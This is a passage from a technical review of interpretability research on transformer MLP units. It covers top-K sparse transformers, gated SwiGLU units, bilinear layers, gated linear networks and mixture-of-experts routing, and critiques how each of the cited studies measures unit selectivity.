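| Test | Ordinary model | Top-K model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 64.1% | 32.6% | 25% |
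| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25.4% | 27.8% | 25% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |

The models score similarly mainly on tests where neither does much better than guessing. Extra width improved perplexity but did not fix this problem. An ordinary model with a hidden state half as wide had about the same perplexity as the sparse one, 11.76, and scored 56.3% on ARC-Easy.

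Some of the drop in performance may come from applying the limit to the residual stream. The stream carries all the information about a token that later layers use, so allowing only 64 active units in it restricts the whole model, whereas a limit inside the MLP restricts only what one layer adds to the stream.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put the rule inside the MLP. Their models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers per token. The MLP computes

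MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

They trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP had M × 256 units, and there was one model for each combination of seven values of M, from 1 to 64, and five values of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and unlimited). Most of the analysis concerns the model with M = 32 and K = 8, where eight of the 8,192 units in each layer (0.1%) can be active on a token.

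Korznikov and colleagues used detection to score 100 randomly chosen units from each of several models. GPT-4o-mini described each unit from its strongest examples, then judged whether each of 20 other texts activated it. Half of these texts did activate the unit, and those with strong activations were more likely to be chosen.

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
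| Dense, same width (M = 32) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss (M = 4) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrow (M = 1) | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | |

Comparison with the dense model of the same width shows that width alone doesn't account for the result. Increasing M from 4 to 32 without the rule raised the score by 0.06, and adding the rule at M = 32 raised it by another 0.20. The sample of 100 units is under 0.3% of the model's 40,960, but it is large enough to establish a difference of this size in the average.

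The scoring procedure may exaggerate the difference. If the texts on which a unit was inactive were chosen at random, they were an especially easy test for the sparse model's units, which are active on only about one token in a thousand. Units in a dense model can be weakly active on many more tokens, and a description based on the strongest examples won't cover those weaker activations.

Korznikov and colleagues also published examples at several levels of activation for 20 random units. They say each unit responds to one understandable concept, and many do look consistent. For example, a unit that responds to "made sure" at full strength still responds mostly to that phrase at half strength. Another unit's label fits only its strongest activations. It is labeled as responding to the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something strange –". At half strength, its examples are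 mostly the word "a", often just after such a phrase. At a tenth of full strength, they are words such as "that", "it" and "in", with no obvious connection to surprises.

These units look far more selective than the argument by Bricken and colleagues would suggest, even though the models were trained on cross-entropy. This is probably because children's stories are simple enough for 8,192 units per layer to cover much of their content. Simple data can also hide a unit's other meanings. If the unit that responds to the moral of a story, as in "learned a lesson", also responded to chemistry, that would not show up in TinyStories.

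### The price in width

Over the 35 models, the loss on held-out stories roughly followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

By this formula, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving K raises it by about 1%. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times as many units to keep the loss constant. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a sign that larger models could also work with very sparse activity.

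Other figures in the study are less encouraging. The dense model with the same loss as the main sparse model has M = 4, so going from no limit to K = 8 took eight times as many units. The formula is also only approximate, predicting a loss of 1.44 for the main model when the actual loss is 1.466. Loss depends so weakly on width that making up this difference would take about 1.6 times as many units.

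Korznikov and colleagues point out that models with expert routing already widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a matching increase in computation. But a router chooses experts before running them. With a top-K rule, the network must compute all 8,192 weighted sums to find the eight largest, so it saves computation only in the second half of the layer.

Wide layers also waste units. A unit outside the top K outputs zero and gets no gradient from that input, so training never changes a unit that never reaches the top K. Korznikov and colleagues reset very rarely active units every 1,000 steps, but with M = 64, 22.9% of units were still dead at the end for K = 8 and 15.7% for K = 16. They chose M = 32 for the main model because only 3.5% of its units were dead.

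### Circuits of a dozen units

Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the fewest MLP units that could reproduce this prediction. They used zero ablation and measured faithfulness and completeness as fractions of the original probability. Eleven units gave a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20.

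The circuit's units are easy to interpret. Early units respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to hunger and to a named character, and later ones promote verbs and the word "eat". When the researchers set the hunger unit to −5 times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

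They repeated the search for 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 or fewer units were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12. Completeness was less consistent. For a sentence about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the "mirror", three units reproduced the prediction, but removing them left 91% of the original probability. Other units evidently support the same word, so the three are sufficient but not necessary.

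The circuits are small partly because the design allows only 40 MLP units in the whole model to be active on any one token. This limit also weakens one of the controls. Removing 11 random units left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged, but there is only about a 1% chance that any of 11 random units is active on a given token. Removing randomly chosen active units would be a fairer comparison. All 16 prompts have an obvious continuation, to which the model gives a probability of over 80%. Each circuit covers one prompt rather than a general ability.

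All 35 models share a random seed and were trained on the data in the same order. This makes comparisons between widths and values of K cleaner, but the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of units to score. They don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs, or whether a second run would produce the same units. The models are also tiny, and Korznikov and colleagues say that models of this size can't represent features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

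### Compressing sparse units into a dense layer

Because the sparse units are known, the model can be used to test other methods, including sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues also used it to observe how polysemantic units form. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 units to produce the same outputs as the middle layer's MLP, which has 8,192 units. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalized error of 7.8%.

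For each sparse unit, they averaged the activations of the dense units over the tokens on which the sparse unit was active, and converted the averages into shares of their total. About 20 dense units accounted for 80% of a typical sparse unit's total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse units accounted for 80% of a dense unit's total. The two figures are consistent, since there are eight sparse units for every dense one and 20 × 8 = 160. The four sparse units with the most influence on one dense unit had nothing obvious in common. They responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promoted body parts, verbs, the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

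The figure of 150 probably overstates the mixing. Eight sparse units are usually active at once, so a dense unit that copied only one of them would also be counted as matching the others active on the same tokens. The same problem affects the finding that sparse units which are often active together correspond to similar sets of dense units. Their averages come partly from the same tokens, so the sets would look similar even if the dense layer kept the features separate.

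Comparing weights avoids some of this difficulty. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the sparse units, counting each in proportion to its share in a given dense unit, and compared the result with the dense unit's own weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, versus 0.15 when they shuffled the shares. The dense unit's weights therefore resemble a blend of the sparse units' weights.

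The dense copy was trained on squared error, not token prediction, so the advantage that cross-entropy gives to vague units can't explain the mixing. A shortage of units is the more likely cause. Adding a dense copy with 8,192 units, enough to give each feature its own unit, would better separate the two explanations.

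## Multiplying two signals: gates inside a unit

Competition makes a unit's activation depend on the other units in its layer. A gate makes it depend on a second signal inside the same unit. Instead of one weighted sum of the residual stream, a *gated linear unit* (GLU) computes two, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the results. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe a version called SwiGLU as the default in modern language models. Its activation is

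h = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

where x is the rescaled residual stream and Swish(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)). The layer then adds h times a third list of weights, w_out, to the stream. Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, so the Llama 3.1 circuits that Arora and colleagues traced consist of units like this. Gemma models use a close relative with GELU in place of Swish.

Swish is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is large and negative. For moderately negative g, it falls to a minimum of about −0.28, so the gate can still let a weak signal through with its sign reversed.

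### One unit, four kinds of input

In a hypothetical unit, the gate detects French text. The input signal, w_in·x, is positive when a plural noun is likely to come next and negative when a singular noun is likely. The output weights raise the score of "les" and lower the score of "le".

| Text | Gate signal | Input signal | Swish(gate signal) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, plural | 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
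| French, singular | 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| English, plural | −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| English, singular | −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

On French text, the unit makes "les" or "le" more likely, depending on the noun. Its effect depends on both the language and whether the noun is plural, so neither "French" nor "plural" alone describes what it responds to.

A gate can therefore make a unit respond to a conjunction of two features. An ungated unit can do this too, but less reliably. Suppose two features have strengths a and b. ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both strengths are 1, and 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. But if one feature has a strength of 3 and the other is absent, the result is 2, which is higher than when both are present with strength 1. The gated version, Swish(a) × b, is 0.73 when both strengths are 1. It is 0 whenever either feature is absent, however strong the other is.

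The same multiplication lets one unit do two jobs, one for each sign of its activation. The two signs have related meanings in the example, but they don't have to. A unit could write in one direction on chess notation and in the opposite direction on recipes. How often both signs occur depends partly on the weights. If w_gate and w_in are identical, the activation is never negative, because Swish(g) always has the same sign as g. If they are perpendicular, all four combinations of the two signals' signs can easily occur.

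Several of the usual measures of selectivity handle negative activations badly. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, the invented unit has a mean activation of 0 on both French and English text. The ranking that Herbst and colleagues used for k-sparse probing compares these means, so it would put the unit last for the concept "French", even though the size of the activation separates the two languages perfectly. The class selectivity index can exceed its supposed maximum of 1. For example, it is 1.02 for a unit that averages 5 on one class, −5 on another and 0 on 98 others. Someone who reads only the strongest positive examples would label the invented unit "French plurals" and miss its negative activations on French singular nouns.

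### A unit for "again"

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that deals with this problem by showing separate examples for each combination of signs. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text like its training data and recorded how often each combination occurred in each unit.

One of Gerstner and Schütze's examples is a unit in the last layer whose output weights point in the direction that raises the score of "again". Its gate and input weights both point roughly the opposite way. The gate signal was positive and the input signal negative on 67.7% of tokens, although they had expected the two signals to usually have the same sign because the gate and input weights are so similar. With these signs, the unit lowers the score of "again", and in the strongest cases the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later".

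The clearest pattern appeared when both signals were negative, on 17.3% of tokens. In the strongest of these cases, "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". Swish turns the negative gate signal into a small negative number, and multiplying this by the negative input signal gives a positive activation, which makes "again" more likely.

These activations never exceeded 1.58. When both signals were positive, the activation reached 3.48, on tokens with no obvious pattern (one was "door", followed by "often"). So lists of the strongest positive and strongest negative activations would both leave out the "once again" cases. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) argues more generally against treating a unit as inactive when the signal entering its nonlinear function is negative, a habit left over from ReLU networks.

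It is hard to know how typical this unit is. Gerstner and Schütze also did not ablate it, so the "once again" activations might be easy to interpret but too small to matter much.

### Six classes of gated unit

The "again" unit first appeared in Gerstner and Schütze's *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (May 2025). The study compares what a unit reads with what it writes, instead of starting with the texts that activate it. The comparison uses the cosine between lists of weights, which is 1 if two lists point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

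Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change the unit's output, because the two minus signs cancel. But it reverses the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out), so only the size of that cosine is meaningful. Gerstner and Schütze use a threshold of 0.5 to define six classes. The shares in the table follow from their counts for the 352,256 units of OLMo-7B.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Effect when the gate is open | Share |
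|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens the direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens the input direction if a separate condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens the input direction if a separate condition holds | 3.5% |
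| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | adds or subtracts the gate direction, in proportion to the input signal | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | writes in a different direction from both | 54.6% |

The hypothetical French unit would be a conditional enrichment unit if its output weights were similar to its input weights, which might happen if both relate to plurals.

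Gerstner and Schütze classified the units of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of units fell outside the orthogonal class, rising to about 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment units. All 12 models had many conditional enrichment units in their early-middle layers. In the last few layers, the typical cosine between input and output weights became negative, and depletion units appeared. Some details varied a lot, with conditional enrichment units making up 68% of the first layer of Yi-6B and conditional depletion units making up 17% of one of the middle layers of OLMo-1B.

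Chance can't explain cosines this large. Two random lists of 4,096 numbers, the length of OLMo-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But 0.5 is a loose standard for saying that a unit strengthens what it detects. At that value, only a quarter of the output's squared length lies along the input direction. Gerstner and Schütze accept that many "enrichment" units probably add related information, such as "Dublin" when the input is "Ireland".

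The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. The units don't form a separate cluster around zero, and many in the orthogonal class lean toward enrichment or depletion. One of the study's examples is a conditional depletion unit whose gate and output weights have a cosine of −0.4992, so a change of less than 0.001 would make it unconditional.

### What the case studies found

For each class, Gerstner and Schütze examined one OLMo-7B unit whose output weights strongly affect a small set of words. They looked at which words its weights resemble and which texts activate it most strongly, positively or negatively.

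- The enrichment unit makes "review" more likely when the model already expects it, for example after the description of a book.
- The conditional enrichment unit does the same for "well", with its strongest activation on "Oh" just before ", well".
- The conditional depletion unit responds to signs of words like "today" and "nowadays" and promotes "these", which makes sense if the model is about to write "these days".
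- The proportional change unit promotes "when" where the text calls for an expression of time.
- The orthogonal output unit promotes "there" after "here or".

The depletion unit, the one for "again", was the hardest to interpret. Based on its weights, it should weaken whatever it detects, but in the "once again" cases it strengthens "again" because the gate signal is negative.

Several of these units seem to use the gate and the input signal to check for the same concept in two ways, which Gerstner and Schütze call *double checking*. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 1), the gate weights are (1, 0) and the input weights are (0, 1). The two weight vectors are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. The unit has a strong positive activation only where both coordinates are positive, a quarter of the plane. If both weight vectors were (1, 0), that region would be half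 the plane. Gerstner and Schütze argue that double checking allows more precise detection, and that this may be why conditional units are more common than unconditional ones.

However, the gate is open over half the plane in both cases. With perpendicular weights, the activation is strongly negative in the other half of that region, so the unit writes the opposite of what it writes for the concept. The response is more precise only if the auditor treats the two signs as separate responses, or if inputs rarely fall in the negative region.

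The examples are also not a representative sample. Gerstner and Schütze say they picked units they expected to be interpretable, all from the last layers. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, give a reason to expect other units to be harder to interpret. They examined every MLP unit in ungated models with 405 million parameters, and only about one in twelve noticeably changed the next-token scores. Five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. The other units mostly affected the inputs to later layers, so comparing their output weights with words would reveal little about their role.

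The 2025 study contains no ablations. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that enrichment units build up information about a subject in the early-middle layers, and that depletion units later remove what the model doesn't need for its next prediction. They left testing this idea to later work.

A gated unit's function is also hard to infer from its weights because its effect can reverse when the gate signal is negative. If x changes slightly while the gate signal stays fixed, the activation changes by Swish(w_gate·x) times the change in w_in·x. When the gate signal is negative, Swish(w_gate·x) is negative too, so an enrichment unit weakens changes along its input direction and a depletion unit strengthens them. Gerstner and Schütze found that units whose input and output weights point the same way tend to have a positive gate signal less often. The units whose weights look most like enrichment may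 therefore be reversed more often, although the reversed effect is weak. Ungated units rarely have this problem. In the small and medium ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained, the weights alone gave the same sign as measurements on real text for 96–99% of units.

Gated and ungated models seem to organize their layers differently. In the ungated 405-million-parameter models, about 83% of units wrote against the direction that activated them, compared with half before training. In smaller ungated models, this tendency was strongest in the first half of the layers, while units that strengthened their input appeared mostly in the second half. Gated models show nearly the reverse pattern. But the studies used different models and training data, so gating may not be the cause. The pattern also doesn't show how selective the units are, because a unit can write with or against its input whether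 it responds to one feature or many.

### Bilinear layers

A different approach is to simplify the gate until the weights reveal exactly what a layer computes. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) drop the nonlinear function, so that each unit is just a product of two weighted sums:

hⱼ = (wⱼ·x)(vⱼ·x)

To see what such a layer does, choose a direction u in its output, such as the direction that raises the score of one class. If oⱼ is the list of output weights of unit j, the layer's effect along u is

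Σⱼ (u·oⱼ)(wⱼ·x)(vⱼ·x) = xᵀBx, where B = Σⱼ (u·oⱼ) wⱼvⱼᵀ

The matrix B contains one number for every pair of inputs, which says how much their product contributes to the result. Replacing B with the average of B and its transpose leaves xᵀBx unchanged and makes the matrix symmetric. Any symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, so the effect becomes

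λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term measures how much of one pattern the input contains, squares it, and adds or subtracts it. For example, a single unit that computes x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of 1/2 and −1/2, and the decomposition is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6, the product x₁x₂. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few patterns explain most of the layer's effect along u, and finding them doesn't require a dataset. Pearce and colleagues report interpretable structure of this kind in image classifiers and small language models.

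The decomposition explains the layer, but it doesn't make the units selective. The function x₁x₂ could come from one unit that multiplies x₁ by x₂ or two units that compute the two squares. The matrix B is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from its eigenvectors, which are usually mixtures of many units' weights, which units the network has. Squaring also removes the sign, so a pattern and its negative have the same effect unless the layer has a constant input to distinguish them.

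The method becomes much harder to use in a large model. Each choice of u has its own matrix, and with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries and up to 4,096 eigenvectors. One bilinear layer computes products of two inputs, two stacked layers compute products of up to four, and 32 layers would compute products of up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. In a transformer, attention and rescaling between the layers also prevent them from being combined into one formula of products. The eigenvectors therefore describe one layer's effect on what comes next, and someone still has to find out what that layer's inputs mean. A SwiGLU model has no exact decomposition of this kind, because Swish is not a simple product.

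### Gated linear networks

*Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) uses the gate to choose a unit's weights instead of multiplying its signal. Each unit has several lists of weights, and the gate selects one according to which side of each of a few randomly placed boundaries the original input falls on. Four boundaries give 16 combinations of sides, so each unit needs 16 lists. Training adjusts only the weights, not the boundaries.

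Every unit outputs a probability for the same yes-or-no target. Let σ be the sigmoid and σ⁻¹ its inverse, which turns a probability p into the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). If z is the original input and W₁(z) contains the weights that the gates in layer 1 select for it, the layer's output is

p₁ = σ(W₁(z) σ⁻¹(p₀))

where p₀ holds the starting probabilities. The next layer applies σ⁻¹ to p₁, which cancels the σ. After L layers, all the inner functions have cancelled:

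p_L = σ(W_L(z) … W₂(z) W₁(z) σ⁻¹(p₀))

For any fixed choice of gates, the product of matrices is a single matrix, so the whole network is one linear map followed by a sigmoid.

Suppose the starting log-odds are (1, −2). Two units in the first layer select the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), which give log-odds of −0.5 and 1. The final unit has the weights (1, 2) and outputs log-odds of 1.5, a probability of 0.82. Multiplying the two layers' weights together first gives the single list (2.5, 0.5), and 2.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) is also 1.5. If the input crosses a boundary and the second unit switches to the weights (0, 1), the single list becomes (0.5, 2.5) and the probability falls to 0.01.

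For any one input, it is therefore easy to calculate how much each starting value contributed to the prediction. The result doesn't carry over to inputs with different gates, though. With 100 units and 16 lists each, there are up to 16¹⁰⁰ combinations of gates, although geometry rules out many of them. The algorithm also keeps every probability slightly away from 0 and 1, and when this limit changes a unit's output, the σ and σ⁻¹ no longer cancel exactly.

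An ordinary ReLU network also becomes linear (apart from a constant) once we fix which units are active, but the pattern of active units depends on everything the earlier layers have learned. In a gated linear network, we can find the pattern by comparing the original input with the fixed boundaries. However, the network learns no features. Veness and colleagues say they give up learned representations to get fast learning from one pass through the data. All the units predict the same target, and a random boundary is unlikely to correspond to anything a person would name, so the network is readable but its units aren't selective in the sense that matters here.

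The design is also awkward for language models. With 16 lists per unit, it needs 16 times as many weights, and a choice among tens of thousands of tokens would have to be split into many yes-or-no decisions.

### Whether gated units are more selective

No published controlled comparison appears to show that gated units are more selective than ungated ones at equal loss. The argument that gates sharpen responses rests on geometry and hand-picked units.

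Existing comparisons measure other things. Lyu and colleagues studied why gated layers perform better. In a simplified theory of very wide two-layer networks with random inputs, they found that gating narrows the gap between the patterns a network learns fastest and slowest, which speeds up training. In experiments with models including GPT-2, gated and ungated versions with the same training loss had a similar gap between performance on training data and on new data. Faster training is enough to explain why developers adopted gates, but it doesn't show whether the resulting units are easier to interpret.

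Oh and colleagues trained gated and ungated models with almost the same number of parameters (123.5 and 123.6 million), which is close to the design such a comparison needs. But they set out to measure how a unit's reading and writing directions relate, and models with matching parameter counts don't necessarily reach the same loss.

Gated and ungated models are difficult to match because a gated unit has three lists of weights and an ungated one has two. The weights for 16,384 ungated units are enough for only about 10,900 gated ones. If features share units because there are too few, the gated model would be at a disadvantage even if the gate helped. With equal widths, the gated model would have 50% more weights and probably a lower loss. A convincing experiment would involve training models at several widths, comparing gated and ungated ones with the same loss, and scoring examples from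 the whole range of activations. Researchers would also have to decide whether a gated unit with one clear meaning for each sign counts as selective or polysemantic.

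## Routing inputs among experts

Unlike a gate inside a unit, which scales one signal, the router in a *mixture of experts* switches whole groups of units on or off before the network computes them. Herbst and colleagues call this design the dominant choice for scaling language models, because a model can have many more weights without using them all on every token. Developers adopted it for efficiency, so any gain in selectivity would be a side effect.

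### How the layer works

An ordinary transformer block sends every token through one MLP. A mixture-of-experts layer has N smaller MLPs, the experts, which are usually of the SwiGLU type. For each token x:

1. The router, often a single matrix, computes one score per expert.
2. It keeps the N_A highest scores and turns them into positive weights gᵢ, for example with a softmax. All other experts get a weight of 0.
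3. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the router keeps the two highest. The softmax of 2 and 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x), and the other two experts are not run. The *routing sparsity* is the fraction of experts used, N_A/N, which here is 2/4 = 0.5. Despite the name, a lower value means sparser routing.

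Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP whose hidden layer contains the units of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's routing weight. The language model OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts of 1,024 units in each layer and uses eight at a time, so at most 8,192 of 65,536 units are non-zero on any token. The router therefore works like a top-K rule that selects units in blocks, though nothing forces activity within a selected block to be sparse.

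Routing could help an auditor in two ways. The units inside an expert might be more selective than those of an ordinary MLP, or a whole expert might have a single function that a person can describe. Either can happen without the other. For example, an expert with one unit for commas, one for chess and one for Portuguese has selective units but no single function. An expert that receives only mathematical notation has a clear function, even if each of its units responds to several unrelated symbols.

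### A toy model with experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds experts to the toy model of superposition. Each expert compresses n features to m numbers and approximately reconstructs them, and a router chooses k of the E experts for each input. When only one expert is active, features in different experts cannot interfere, so routing limits how many features share the same space.

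To measure superposition, they used the fact that a feature's direction has a length of about 1 if the expert represents it fully and 0 if the expert ignores it. The sum of the squared lengths, ‖Wᵉ‖², is then roughly the number of features the expert represents. Dividing by m and averaging over experts gives

features per dimension = (1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

where pₑ is how often the router uses expert e. An expert that stores three features in two dimensions has a value of 1.5, and anything above 1 indicates superposition.

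One study compared a dense model that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions with three routed models of the same total size. The routed models had 4 experts with five dimensions each, 10 experts with two, or 20 experts with one. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell toward 1 as the number of experts rose.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduction in superposition to sparser routing, but the three routed models used 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so routing sparsity barely differed among them. The main difference was how finely the layer was divided. In other experiments, they kept one expert active and increased the total number of experts, which does make routing sparser. Most experts in those models had less superposition than the dense model, but the models also had more total capacity, which could itself reduce superposition.

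The formula is also ambiguous because the paper describes pₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight after selection. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average. But the weights add up to 1, so dividing by k would make the result k times too small and artificially lower the scores of the models with 10 and 20 experts, which have k = 2 and k = 5.

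The dense model also reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In this study, "monosemantic" means free of superposition. As Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge, perpendicular features can still be spread over several units, so the result is only indirect evidence about single units.

They also examined 1,000 experts from 100 trained models. With an ordinary random start, 461 of the experts had no feature free of superposition. Experts with exactly one superposition-free feature handled about 10% of all inputs, 18% of inputs containing that feature, and 67% of inputs containing only that feature. So even in a toy model, inputs containing a feature often go to experts other than the one that represents it most cleanly. A separate expert for every combination of features would remove the need for superposition,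 but with 100 features and at most three present at once, that would take 161,700 experts.

### Are units inside experts more selective?

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in six language models with experts and six dense ones. They used k-sparse probing on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a markup language for mathematics), 20 features of code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. In models with experts, probes using a single unit (k = 1) often had near-perfect F1 scores. Scores were lower in dense models, with the largest gap at k = 1.

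To test whether the difference came from having more parameters, they also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total (7 billion) but uses seven times as many on each token. OLMoE still scored clearly higher. Among the models with experts, Mixtral-8x7B (routing sparsity 0.25) scored noticeably lower than sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 0.06). Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing is the main reason for the greater selectivity, and that the industry's move toward sparser models is also making them more monosemantic.

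This conclusion depends on how the scores were chosen, since taking the best result over all layers and experts gives models with many experts more chances at a high score. At k = 1, each probe uses only the top-ranked unit of its expert or dense layer, so the number of candidates equals the number of probes. If every layer has experts, that number can be calculated from the layer and expert counts listed in the paper.

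| Model | Routing sparsity | Units | Probes per concept at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 0.35 million | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 0.35 million | 36 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 3.7 million | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 2.2 million | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1.0 million | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.09 | 2.8 million | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.06 | 4.7 million | 3,055 |
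| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 4.7 million | 6,144 |

The models with sparser routing also have more probes to choose from, so either difference could explain the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3. The total number of units is less likely to explain it, since Mixtral has more than three times as many units as OLMoE. Unit count could still matter in the OLMo comparison, where the model with experts has three times as many units as the dense one.

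Reporting only the best of many probes inflates accuracy more when each probe has little test data. Suppose every probe's true accuracy is 90%. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives on average one in 16 of the 5,000 tokens, or about 312, and a quarter of these, 78, form the test set. A probe has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of classifying all 78 correctly. With 6,144 independent probes, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 81%. In a dense model with 36 layers and 1,250 test tokens, the best layer's probe would score about 92%. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so the best expert was apparently chosen by its test score.

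Using only the tokens that the router sent to the expert creates a second problem. Half of the original 5,000 tokens are positive, so a probe that always predicts that the concept is present has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. But if 95% of the tokens reaching an expert have the concept, the same probe has an F1 score of 0.97. The higher score comes from the router's choice of tokens, not from the unit's selectivity. Choosing the best expert for each concept favors these cases.

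Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, and they deliberately use it to study what happens inside an expert. Their appendices describe no rebalancing of the routed tokens and no correction for the number of experts. Selection should raise scores at every k, so it can't easily explain why the lead is largest at k = 1. However, scores at larger k are close to 1, which leaves little room for a lead. The results are consistent with units being more selective in models with experts, but they don't establish this.

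A fairer test would score each unit on all 5,000 tokens, counting it as zero whenever the router skips its expert, since the unit then contributes nothing to the output. It would use separate data to choose the best expert. It would also divide each dense layer into as many random groups of units as the mixture-of-experts model has experts, so that both models have the same number of chances at a high score.

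### Does an expert have one job?

For the second claim, Herbst and colleagues labeled all the experts in 14 layers of three models, about 1,100 experts. The router can choose an expert that contributes little, so they measured each expert's contribution to the residual stream as gᵢ(x) times the length of its output Eᵢ(x). They ran the models on 2 million tokens, split into 32-token excerpts, and kept the 40 excerpts with the largest contributions for each expert. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label for each expert based on 20 of these excerpts and the words the expert promoted. It then judged whether the label fitted ten of the remaining 20 excerpts and ten excerpts from other experts.

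Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Always answering "yes" would again give an F1 score of 0.67. Some labels are very specific. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE completes terms from role-playing games, such as "damage" after "resistance to physical".

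The scores show that an expert's largest contributions usually have something in common, but they reveal little about the rest. If OLMoE's router spreads tokens evenly, each expert processes an eighth of them, or 250,000 of the 2 million, while its label is based on 20 excerpts. An expert that handled only role-playing games would process far fewer tokens than that on ordinary text. Herbst and colleagues report that the router sends the expert with that label mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into". The label may describe the expert's strongest effect but omit most of what it does, as "days of the week" did for the invented unit.

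The failures also suggest that some labels are too simple. One expert got the label "common abbreviations" because 11 of its 20 excerpts contained "i.e.", but it also completed "j" to "jungle" and "An" to "Answers". The label had perfect precision on the test excerpts but a recall of only 0.3.

To check the labels against the experts' effects, the researchers chose 30 experts from three layers of OLMoE and had Gemini write 20 test sentences for each. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" should trigger the expert, which should then promote "room". They calculated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target word's score. In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or among the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router did not choose the labeled expert on sentences written for other experts.

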